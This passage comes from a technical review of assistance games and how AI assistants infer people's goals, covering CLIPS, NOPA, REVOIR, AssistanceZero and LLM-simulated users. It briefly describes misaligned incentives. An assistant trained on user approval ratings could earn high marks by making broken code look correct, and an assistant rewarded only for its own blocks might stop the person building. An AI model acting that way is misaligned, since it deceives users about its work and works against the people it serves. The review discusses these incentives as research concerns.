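where $c$ is a possible selection of actions. Suppose the plan for the yellow gem has three notable actions, one of which is for the assistant to hand over a red key, and the person mentions one of the three. The language model gives the request for a red key a probability of 0.02 if that is the action the person has in mind, and 0.0001 otherwise. The sentence then has a probability of about 0.0067 under this plan. Under a plan that doesn't involve a red key, it has a probability of 0.0001, so hearing it multiplies the odds in favour of the yellow gem by about 67.

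Like the rational speech act model, the approach assumes that people choose useful things to say. But the modelled speaker doesn't compare each sentence with everything else they could have said, which saves a lot of computation.

A person's actions and words together can make their goal clear when neither would alone. In one household example, somebody puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't include a number, but there are three plates, so CLIPS brings three forks and three knives. In one of the gem puzzles, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS picks up both.

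### The assistant's own actions are not evidence

The joint plan also predicts the assistant's own actions, so the assistant can go wrong by treating those actions as evidence of the person's goal. Suppose the person can reach gem A alone but needs the assistant's help to reach gem B. At each step, the assistant stands still with probability 0.9 under the joint plan for A and 0.3 under the plan for B. If the assistant starts at 50/50, stands still for three steps and counts this as evidence, the odds for A rise to 27 to 1. It is then 96% sure that the person doesn't need help, only because it hasn't helped so far.

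An outside observer could reasonably draw this conclusion about two people following the same plan, but the assistant can't, because its actions came from its own decisions and not from the person's plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat the assistant's actions as interventions, written $\mathbf{do}(a^R)$ in causal notation. The assistant takes into account how its actions changed the world, but it updates its belief about the goal only from what the person does and says.

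Javdani and colleagues describe the opposite version of the same mistake. If a robot arm moves towards the cup it predicts the person wants and then infers the goal from the arm's position, its own movement raises its confidence in that prediction. They avoid this by inferring the goal only from the person's joystick input.

### From the belief to the help

CLIPS chooses its action with QMDP, in the form that minimises expected cost:

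$$a^R = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{i} w_i\, \hat{Q}_i(s, a^H, a),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of the $i$th hypothesis about the goal and plan. The estimates $\hat{Q}_i$ are the same kind of quantity that CLIPS already uses to predict the person's actions. The human model therefore does two jobs, and choosing the help takes little extra planning once the assistant has done the inference. This is one of the clearest ways in which a cognitive model can save computation in an assistance game.

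Averaging also makes the assistant more cautious. In one puzzle, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, and there are two. The first gives access to both the blue gem and the green gem, and the second doesn't. Suppose there is a 55% chance that the person wants the blue gem and a 45% chance that they want the green one. Opening the second door gets them to the blue gem in four steps, but the green gem would then take thirty. Opening the first gets them to either gem in six. The expected number of steps is 6 for the first door and 15.7 for the second, so the assistant opens the first, even though the second is better for the more likely goal.

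Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared QMDP with an assistant that draws one goal at random from its belief and follows the best plan for that goal. In a similar puzzle, the random method sometimes left a likely gem out of reach. But it did better than QMDP in the only gem puzzle where CLIPS inferred the goal badly, because it was occasionally right while QMDP consistently gave the wrong help.

### How well did CLIPS help?

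Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and on 25 problems in a simulated home, where there were 6 to 12 possible goals, such as setting the table for three. They also showed the gem puzzles to 100 people, who judged which gems the person being helped might want and how the assistant should help. Plan length in the table is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means that the pair's plan was 26% longer. The last two columns give the correlation with the 100 people's average judgements.

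| Method, gem puzzles | Probability of true goal | Plan length | Match with people on goals | Match with people on help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Language only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal reading, most efficient way | – | 1.55 | – | 0.47 |

Actions alone were almost useless in the gem puzzles, where guessing among the four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25. People averaged 0.67. No method could reach 1 because some puzzles fit more than one gem. In the simulated home, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from language alone and 0.25 from actions alone. Both of those methods took about 30% longer than CLIPS, and literal instruction following took 48% longer.

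This is strong evidence that combining words and actions improves the inference, but the results on helpfulness are less conclusive. The researchers wrote the puzzles, including what the person did and said, and a simulated person then finished each task with the assistant. The simulated person followed a joint plan unless the assistant was clearly failing to cooperate, and so behaved much as CLIPS assumes people do. CLIPS did not help any of the 100 human participants, who only watched and gave their opinions.

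The researchers also compared CLIPS with GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images. GPT-4V gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29, and its judgements had almost no relation to people's. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model was a preview from late 2023 and often misread the picture, for example by naming keys that weren't there or missing a door in front of a gem.

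Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models on an expanded set of two-player gem puzzles. Their own system uses a small language model to turn the rules and pictures into a formal planning problem, then applies inverse planning. Its correlation with people's judgements was 0.78, compared with 0.81 for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, and 0.36 for GPT-4o. The gap between o3 and their system is well within the margin of error, so inverse planning no longer had a clear lead on this task. It was still ahead on some others. When the rules changed so that one key could open several doors, the inverse-planning system scored 0.75 and o3 fell to 0.52.

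The small language model scored only 0.53 on the two-player puzzles when it was given the formal planning problem but had to judge the goals itself. The Bayesian calculation therefore helped that model substantially. More recent language models may need it less, at least for puzzles this small.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state two limits of CLIPS. It goes through every goal on the list, along with every selection of actions the person might mention. This was feasible with at most twelve goals, but even then the planning took some computation. The gem puzzles required sixteen plans, one for each combination of four gems and four assumptions about how much effort each action takes, and each search could examine up to 262,144 states. For the simulated home, the researchers replaced the search with a handwritten formula because searching was either too slow or too unreliable. They suggest that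 sequential Monte Carlo could handle longer lists of goals.

The other limit is that CLIPS never asks questions, which it inherits from QMDP. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend belief-space planning to fix this.

### Proposing goals and rejecting them

Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, had already found a way to help with a longer list of goals. They used the same simulated home and adapted an existing test, Watch-And-Help, in which an assistant watches a recording of somebody doing a task and then helps them do it again. Their online version has no recording, so the assistant has to infer the goal while helping. There are 661 possible goals, most of which are to put some combination of three to seven items in the fridge or dishwasher.

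NOPA uses a neural network to propose 20 goals instead of planning for all 661. The network bases its proposals on a comparison of the home's current state with its state at the start. For each goal, a planner predicts what the person would do over the next 15 steps. If the person does something outside that plan, NOPA drops the goal. It draws 20 new proposals when none are left or when the 15 steps are over. This test is cruder than Bayes' rule because one unexpected action eliminates a goal, but the network can propose the same goal again later.

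The assistant doesn't pursue any of the 20 goals as a whole. It looks for a useful subgoal $e$, such as a plate on the table, and scores it by

$$V(e) = p(e)\,\max\big(L_M(e) - L_H(e),\, 0\big) - L_H(e) - 5\,D(e).$$

Here $p(e)$ is the share of the 20 hypotheses that include the subgoal, $L_M$ and $L_H$ are the numbers of steps the person and the assistant would need to achieve it, and $D$ is how much achieving it would add to the disorder in the home. Suppose the person would need 30 steps to fetch a plate, the assistant would need 10, and moving the plate adds one unit of disorder. If 90% of the hypotheses include the plate, the score is $18 - 10 - 5 = 3$. If only 60% do, the score is −3, and the assistant does better to stand still and watch.

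The scoring leads to some sensible behaviour. When the assistant knows that the person needs plates but not which table they are for, it hands the plates to the person. If it has picked up a fork that turns out to be unnecessary, it puts the fork back.

Puig and colleagues tested NOPA on 100 tasks in two apartments that it had not seen in training. They measured speedup, which is the time the simulated person needed alone divided by the time needed with the assistant, minus one. An assistant that was told the goal achieved 1.29, which would cut a 100-step task to about 44 steps. NOPA came closer to this than any other method that had to infer the goal. Its lead shrank considerably without the inverse-planning check, because the assistant then kept bad proposals from the network for longer. The final guesses alone understate the check's value, because it also made the inference accurate earlier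 in the task, when the assistant could still help.

Ten people then took the simulated person's place in 40 trials. Some trials had no assistant and others used one of two simpler assistants, so only about ten trials tested NOPA. The methods ranked in the same order as before, and NOPA's speedup with real people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated person, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Still, the result is more relevant than the judgements of people who only watched, because these people worked with the assistant themselves.

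NOPA doesn't ask questions either. It can afford to watch because the person is always busy with the task.

### What a question is worth

An assistant that can ask needs to compare the cost of a question with how much the answer would improve its help. If the interaction ends once the assistant acts, the value of a question is

$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[\max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b_m(\theta)\, G(a, \theta)\Big] - c,$$

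where $m$ is the answer, $b_m$ is the belief after hearing it, $G(a, \theta)$ is how well action $a$ serves goal θ, and $c$ is the cost of the question. In the example where QMDP waits for ever, a clear answer gives $5 - 1 = 4$. If the person's answer is right only 80% of the time, the best help afterwards is worth $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 5 = 3$ on average, so the question is worth 2. Below 60% reliability, it isn't worth asking.

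Decision theorists have used this calculation since the 1960s. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to assistants that work in ordinary language. In its method, REVOIR, a language model proposes a handful of things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then predicts how a user with each intention would answer a question and estimates how much the answer would improve the assistant's response. REVOIR asks the best question only if doing so is worth more than acting now.

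Many other assistants choose the questions that reduce uncertainty the most, or keep asking until the entropy of the belief is low enough. This can waste questions. Suppose breakfast is equally likely to be porridge or flapjacks, and equally likely to have honey or berries in it. Asking about either the honey or the flapjacks would remove one bit of uncertainty, but if the assistant's next decision is whether to heat the oven, only the question about flapjacks helps.

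Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on 2,000 ambiguous questions. Versions that asked questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR when they ran on GPT-5.4-mini. Simply giving that model more time to reason didn't help much. Above low effort, it asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning on its answer.

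The other test was a household simulation called ADAPT, in which users have hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of preferences that the result satisfies. REVOIR scored between 56% and 59%, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask good questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked. That last comparison slightly favors REVOIR, because it had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it scored between 49% and 52%, about the same as always asking, but with an eleventh of the questions.

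If wrong help is easy to undo, the assistant can also learn the goal by acting and letting the person correct it. In the two-goal example, suppose instead that wrong help lowers the value of the outcome by only 0.5 and the person immediately points out the mistake. Acting at once is then worth 5 half the time and 4.5 otherwise, for an average of 4.75, which is better than asking. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed users to correct answers in this way, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the others needed more.

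All the users in these tests were simulated by language models. REVOIR's model of the user differed from the one that simulated the user, which made the test harder than if the two had matched. But real people may ignore questions or lose patience in ways that neither model captures. In the household test, REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before acting. It isn't yet designed for tasks where the person and the assistant both act, which is the normal case in an assistance game.

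### More than one question ahead

REVOIR evaluates only one question at a time, so it can stop asking too early. Suppose there are four equally likely goals, and each yes/no question rules out half of the remaining goals but reduces the reward by 1. The right help earns 5, the wrong help loses 5, and a safe option, such as clearing the table, earns 1 whatever the goal. After one question, two goals remain, so choosing between them earns 0 on average and the safe option is still better. Since one question wouldn't change what the assistant does, it clears the table without asking and earns 1. Two questions would have identified the goal and earned $5 - 2 = 3$.

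A belief-space planner would find the better plan by looking two questions ahead, but the computation grows quickly. With five questions to consider at each step and five possible answers to each, it has to evaluate 25 beliefs to look one question ahead, 625 for two and 15,625 for three. When a language model has to generate every answer and update every belief, even looking two questions ahead takes a lot of computation.

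Planning further ahead is more practical if the questions have a simple structure. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) considers a robot whose user may have left something out of the instructions because they assumed it would happen anyway. The candidates for this missing goal are bottlenecks, states that the user may expect any successful plan to pass through. The robot can ask about each one, and a planner finds the best order of questions by solving an MDP whose states record the answers so far. With 20 candidates, each of which can be unasked, confirmed or ruled out, the MDP has about 3.5 billion states. The method first removes the candidates the robot could never achieve. If eight remain, there are only 6,561 states, and the resulting strategy is provably still optimal for the original problem.

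Other researchers have kept the full problem but search only part of it. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that gives advice and has to plan without knowing the person's reward function or biases. Laidlaw and colleagues use a neural network to guide a tree search that takes uncertainty about the goal into account.

Deeper planning doesn't help if the true goal is missing from the assistant's belief. REVOIR simulates answers only from users whose intentions are already on its list, so it assigns no value to the chance that an open question will reveal a goal outside that list.

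## Can large-scale learning do the job without a cognitive model?

Most of the assistants described so far infer a goal by listing candidates and weighing them, so they can't help with a goal that isn't on the list. A neural network trained on many examples of people pursuing known goals doesn't need a list, because it can learn to predict the goal directly from what someone has done. Laidlaw and colleagues took this approach with AssistanceZero, which they trained to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft.

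### The building game

The game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. Only the person sees the finished house, shown as a transparent blueprint. At every step, each player can do nothing, move, break a block or place one. A placement specifies a position and a block type, so there are more than 20,000 actions. Only a few are possible at any moment because players can't reach far.

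The shared reward depends on the distance $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current state $s$ into the goal house θ. Each step earns

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A correct block therefore earns 1 and a mistake costs 1. Some help requires little knowledge of the goal. Once the person has outlined the house, for example, the assistant can dig out the foundation, but it can't add the decorations without knowing much more.

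Inferring the goal is easier than it would be if all $10^{400}$ possible goals were equally likely. Each game uses a house from a collection that volunteers built for an earlier project, with separate houses for training and testing. Houses have walls, roofs and doors in fairly predictable places, so an assistant that has learned what houses look like has much less uncertainty about the goal.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

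Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. It plays many games and makes an action more likely if the reward that followed was higher than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but the assistant it trained contributed nothing when the goal was hidden.

The main problem is probably noise in the reward. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that a block belongs in a certain place. Placing it earns 0.2 on average, but each attempt earns either 1 or −1, so it takes about a hundred attempts to distinguish the gain clearly from chance. The reward also counts the person's actions, which the assistant can't control directly. Early in training, the assistant places most blocks incorrectly, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to stop building.

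Laidlaw and colleagues then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for choosing the right block type. With both changes, and without the network's memory, the assistant built 7% of the house. But the first change means the two players no longer share a reward. They point out that such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

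### Four outputs and a search

AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by trying out promising sequences of moves. AlphaZero knows the result of every move. In the building game, the assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor whether a block is correct, because both depend on the hidden house. The network therefore reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

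- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- for each position in the grid, a probability for each type of block in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the person could take next.

The search uses these outputs as follows:

1. At a history $h$, it picks the assistant action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h, a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{b} N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a)}.$$

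Here $Q$ is the average reward found so far after that action, $\pi$ is the network's first output, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried.

2. It draws an action for the person from the fourth output.
3. It works out the next state and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted house.
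4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it hasn't visited before, takes the network's estimate of the reward from there, and uses the total to update $Q$ for every action along the way.

The search does this 100 times for each decision in training and 20 times in play, then favours the actions it tried most often.

After each batch of games, training moves the first output towards the actions the search preferred, the second towards the reward the pair earned, and the other two towards the real house and the person's real actions. The simulator chose the house, so training can use it after the game. PPO had to learn from a noisy score, but this network is given the right answer for every position in the grid.

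Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 games with houses from the test set and a simulated person who imitated human players:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person about a fifth of their actions, and the pair completed more of the house. Turning off the search during play didn't change these results, so the search is mainly a way of training the network, which can then respond without planning. A version of the network without memory built nothing useful, as expected, since the evidence about the goal is spread over the whole game.

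These results come with no guarantee of how close the assistant is to the best possible one. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have such a guarantee, but for a much simpler game.

### A belief made of blocks

The network's third output is an approximate belief. An exact belief would need a probability for each of the $10^{400}$ houses, whereas the network produces only 11,000 numbers, ten for each position. The probability it gives a complete house is the product

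$$\hat{p}(\theta \mid h) = \prod_{x} \hat{p}_x(\theta_x \mid h),$$

where $\theta_x$ is the block at position $x$. This treats the positions as independent, which they aren't. Suppose a wall of 100 blocks is either all oak or all stone, with equal probability. The network can express this only by giving oak a probability of 50% at each position. Taken literally, that makes an all-oak wall as unlikely as tossing 100 heads in a row.

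In this game the error does little harm. The reward adds up block by block, so the expected reward for placing an oak block depends only on the probability of oak at that position. The network also makes new predictions after every action, so when the person places one stone block, it can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall. It also updates its predictions after imagined actions in the search, so AssistanceZero can account for what it will learn later, which QMDP can't do.

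The approximation would be more harmful if the reward depended on how the parts fit together. Suppose a person is equally likely to want a gate made entirely of oak or entirely of stone, and there is a reward only if both halves are right. An all-oak gate has a 50% chance of being right, but multiplying the separate probabilities for each half gives 25%. Programming has many goals like this, because one wrong line can make an otherwise correct program fail.

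### Which model of the person?

AssistanceZero trains with a simulated person, so it still needs a human model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two maximise reward, one trained with PPO, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other with AlphaZero. Three imitate recordings of real players. The other three use piKL, which starts from an imitation model and uses tree search to shift its choices towards actions that earn more reward. All the human data came from 18 sessions with five people, and half of the sessions included an expert human assistant.

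The table compares the two reward-maximising models with the other models, in the versions that used all 18 sessions. Cross entropy measures how badly a model predicts the next action of a real person building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross entropy | House built in 5 minutes | House built in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
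| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

A cross entropy of 1.89 is equivalent to giving the person's actual next action a probability of about 15% each time. A score of 1.98 corresponds to about 14%, 6.85 to 0.1%, and 12.23 to about one in 200,000. Guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions would score 9.9, so the PPO model, at 12.23, predicted people worse than blind guessing. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with reward-maximising models did worst.

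This is strong evidence against assuming that people are simply efficient, but weaker evidence against cognitive models in general, because adding planning improved on imitation alone. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but it built far too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. Adding planning, as the piKL models do, brought its speed close to that of real people, and these models also produced the best assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore chose imitation plus planning, even though it was slightly worse at predicting the next action.

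The test of Boltzmann rationality was also rather harsh. A Boltzmann model with β = 0 would also score about 9.9, so one with a lower β would have predicted these people better than the PPO model did. Part of the PPO model's poor score therefore comes from overconfidence.

More importantly, none of the eight was a model of someone who plans only a few steps at a time, like the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use. Such a model might explain slow and untidy building without being trained to imitate people. There is some evidence that richer planning models suit this kind of task. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people watched an agent start rearranging blocks and judged which of two arrangements it was aiming for, or inferred its actions. The predictions of a planning model called GenEA had a correlation of 0.88 with their judgements, well above those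 of a standard robot planner and simple rules of thumb. But these were observers' judgements, and a human model used to train an assistant has to predict what builders do.

The chosen model also plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so any signalling in its behaviour must come from the recordings. AssistanceZero therefore had little chance to learn how people act when they want to be understood.

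### Sixteen people and a house

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained another assistant roughly the way developers train language models. It first learned to predict the actions in 10,000 simulated building sessions without seeing the goals, then to imitate the expert human assistant. With the chosen human model as the simulated person, this assistant built 3% of the house and saved hardly any work. AssistanceZero built 26% and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179.

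Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order and without knowing which assistant was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high, for example, they could break one or two blocks and it would remove the rest of the extra blocks.

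This is better evidence than we have for CLIPS, whose human participants only watched. The sample is small, though, and the imitation-trained assistant was a weak baseline because it learned from only nine sessions of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would be hard to apply because single actions such as moving left mean little by themselves. The study shows that a learned assistant can be useful, but we can't tell whether a cognitive model would have done better because they did not test an inverse-planning assistant in the game.

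### What the training requires

AssistanceZero needs a collection of goals to train on, a fast simulator and recordings of real people. Training ran for 500 rounds, each with 64 steps in 256 parallel games, or about 8 million steps in total. The search made 100 passes per step, or about 800 million passes. Minecraft itself would have been too slow, so the researchers wrote a replica that runs about 100 times faster. Volunteers could not have played 8 million steps either, which is why the human model matters so much.

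Inverse planning needs none of this training, but it does need the rules of the environment, a prior over goals and a way to propose them, and it has to do much of its planning while the person waits. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a paper on household robots, criticises goal-inference methods for needing a complete list of goals and for taking too long to become confident when the list is large. The second criticism doesn't apply to assistants that average over goals and can start helping early. The paper also criticises methods that predict only the person's next actions, because they ignore the purpose behind them. AssistanceZero partly avoids both this problem and the first one, since it predicts the goal as well as the actions and doesn't need a list.

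The two approaches would probably differ most on unusual goals. The test houses were new to AssistanceZero, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. If somebody started building a bridge, the network would probably keep predicting parts of a house. An inverse planner could recognise the bridge without training on bridges, provided that its list of possible goals included one.

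### Conversation as an assistance game

Millions of people have typed requests to chatbots, which gives developers of conversational assistants a large collection of human goals and behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to turn this into an assistance game. The actions are messages, and the goals are written descriptions of tasks. One language model plays the person, and another, which can see the description, judges whether the assistant has completed the task. In a programming task, some of the tests that define the goal could be hidden from the simulated person. The assistant would then be rewarded for fixing bugs that the simulated person would never notice.

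Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in much this way. Each simulated user had a goal taken from a real conversation. The assistant saw only the messages, while two judges also saw the goal and scored the whole conversation. The researchers varied only the simulated users. Some were ordinary language models told to play a user, and others were fine-tuned on real people's messages to ChatGPT.

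They then compared each trained assistant with the original, untrained one on tasks from real conversations. An assistant that had not improved would win 50% of the time.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55% |
| Role-playing model, real opening messages | 60% |
| Role-playing model, varied personalities | 61% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users | 68% |
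| Larger model fine-tuned on real users | 75% |

A larger role-playing model brought no significant improvement. The result also held with 283 real people, who chose between the assistants' replies while working on a piece of writing. Against the untrained assistant, the one trained with the basic role-player won 51% of comparisons, which is no better than chance, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58%.

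Role-playing models tend to be too cooperative and predictable, so an assistant can do well with them without learning to cope with real users. With the basic role-player as the simulated user, the assistants from the two kinds of training scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the fine-tuned model as the simulated user, the assistant trained with the role-player scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5.

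As in Minecraft, a human model based on real behaviour produced a better assistant than an idealised one. But 58% is a modest gain, the assistants were small, and the training made no significant difference to mathematics or programming tasks. Suh and colleagues also did not test a simulated user that combined human data with explicit planning, which worked best in Minecraft.

### Users who give marks

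The fine-tuned users in that study follow a method from *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains a model on real conversations to write the user's turns. The model receives a general statement of what the user wants, without the details, and also learns when to end the conversation. The statement plays the role of θ in an assistance game, and the model is a human model learned entirely from data.

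In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) added an evaluation step. Before each message, their simulated user writes a private thought about the assistant's last reply and rates that reply from 1 to 5. Their largest model predicted real users' messages far better than a model of the same size that was only told to play a user. It was as uncertain about each next piece of text as if it were choosing between about 3 equally likely options, compared with 15 for the role-playing model. Using its ratings as the reward in reinforcement learning also removed the need for a separate judge. This cut the computation by more than half, and the resulting assistants were about as good.

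Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, generated the private thoughts and ratings in the training data as guesses at what real users had been thinking, so the simulated user's opinions come partly from Gemini.

A more serious objection is that these ratings are a form of approval. Naous and colleagues restrict the private thoughts to things a user could notice, which makes the simulation more realistic. But a user who can't see a bug will give broken code a high rating, so an assistant trained on such ratings could earn higher ones by making its work look right. Assistance games were meant to remove this incentive, and Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal at least reduces it, because the judge is given the goal and can run the hidden tests. Such a judge could still be combined with a realistic simulated user who reacts to the assistant, but this would require the extra computation.

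### Inference without training

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also treat conversation as an assistance game, but their method, REVOIR, does the inference and planning during the conversation instead of training an assistant beforehand. REVOIR outperformed a fine-tuned assistant in the household test. This is some of the strongest evidence that explicit reasoning about goals can still improve on training, although both assistants dealt only with simulated users.

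REVOIR also depends heavily on large-scale learning, because it uses a language model at every step. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the model rate in words how well each intention fits the conversation, because its raw probabilities can change with irrelevant details such as typos or text length. In the household test, REVOIR did better when it tracked each preference separately than when it tracked complete sets of preferences, at least when it had no examples of other users to learn from. Tracking preferences separately resembles AssistanceZero's block-by-block belief.

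### Can language models already infer goals?

If a language model could reliably tell what somebody wants from what they do, an assistant might need neither a cognitive model nor special training. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested this on four kinds of planning puzzle in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026). They gave the models the rules, a list of possible goals (about 14 on average), and some of the actions in a plan. They compared the models with a classical method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must include. That method favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks among the observed actions.

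| Method | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, nearly matched the classical landmark method when it was given the whole plan. Its lead with only 10% of the plan is misleading, because an answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first. At that point GPT-OSS-20B named about five goals on average, while the landmark method named only 1.3. GPT-4o was no more accurate with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, so it seems to have relied on which goals were plausible in general and made little use of the actions.

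The prompt required each model to score the goals before explaining its reasoning, and GPT-5.4 produced only about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with 7,000 to 11,000 for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.4 might have done much better with more reasoning, so these results don't show that larger models are worse at inferring goals. The landmark method was also much faster, taking about three seconds per problem, while GPT-OSS-20B took about 100 or more on the researchers' own computer.

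Adding the structure of inverse planning to a language model can improve goal inference. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) reports that such a combination inferred the goals of someone searching an apartment more accurately than GPT-4 alone. Kim and colleagues' related method, however, made goal inference worse. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a similar system for a robot that helps with construction. For each structure the person might be building, a language model predicts what they would do, and the robot compares this with what they did. The robot avoids solving a planning problem for every goal, but it still has to consider each candidate goal in turn.

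### From inference to help

An assistant also has to act on what it infers. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated phone user who never states a goal. For example, if the user has started a shopping list and a flatmate texts that the soap has run out, the assistant might offer to add soap. The two best models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, each completed 42% of 143 such tasks. Claude succeeded in all four attempts on only 18% of the tasks.

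This result understates how well the models inferred goals, because an assistant could make the right offer and then fail to carry it out. The simulated user accepted 78% of Claude's offers, but that figure leaves out the occasions when Claude should have offered help and didn't. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found an apparently larger gap between understanding and action. Its agents share a simulated home but have different private information and can send only a few messages. To succeed, an agent may have to realise that its partner can't see into a room and needs to know what is there. On the harder half of the 300 tasks, none of seven leading models completed any single task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45% of direct questions about what their partners knew.

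The researchers generated the harder tasks mostly from examples that earlier models had failed, and requiring success on all three attempts is a strict standard. Averaged over single attempts, Gemini-Pro completed 7% of the harder tasks and answered 63% of the questions correctly. On the standard tasks, it completed 39% but answered only 28% of the questions correctly. A model's accuracy on questions about what other people know therefore poorly predicts how well it will help them.

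## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

Many of the methods described so far use a human model to reduce computation. The speed is of little use if the model leads the assistant to the wrong goal, and watching the person for longer may not help. Suppose somebody prefers tea but takes coffee out of habit on 60% of mornings, because the coffee jar stands in front of the tea tin. The assistant starts at 50/50 between "prefers tea" and "prefers coffee". In its human model, people take the drink they prefer 70% of the time and the other one 30% of the time. Each coffee multiplies the odds that the person prefers coffee by 7/3, and each tea divides them by 7/3. After ten mornings, with six coffees and four teas, the assistant is 84% sure that the person prefers coffee. After fifty, with thirty coffees and twenty teas, it is 99.98% sure.

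The assistant's model allows for random mistakes, which cancel out over time, but this habit always biases choices in the same direction. A wrong prior over goals does less damage, because evidence gradually corrects it as long as the true goal has some probability. An assistant that knew about the jar would draw the opposite conclusion from the same mornings. If it expected people who prefer tea to take coffee 60% of the time and people who prefer coffee to take it 95% of the time, the four teas would be strong evidence of a preference for tea, and after ten mornings it would be 99.6% sure of that preference.

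*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulations to compare a robot that knows how a person is irrational with one that wrongly assumes the person is Boltzmann rational. The robot that knew could often infer the reward well. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy by far more than accuracy varied between kinds of irrationality. In one example, the person plans at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a better one is more than four steps away. The robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

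### Can an assistant learn the biases too?

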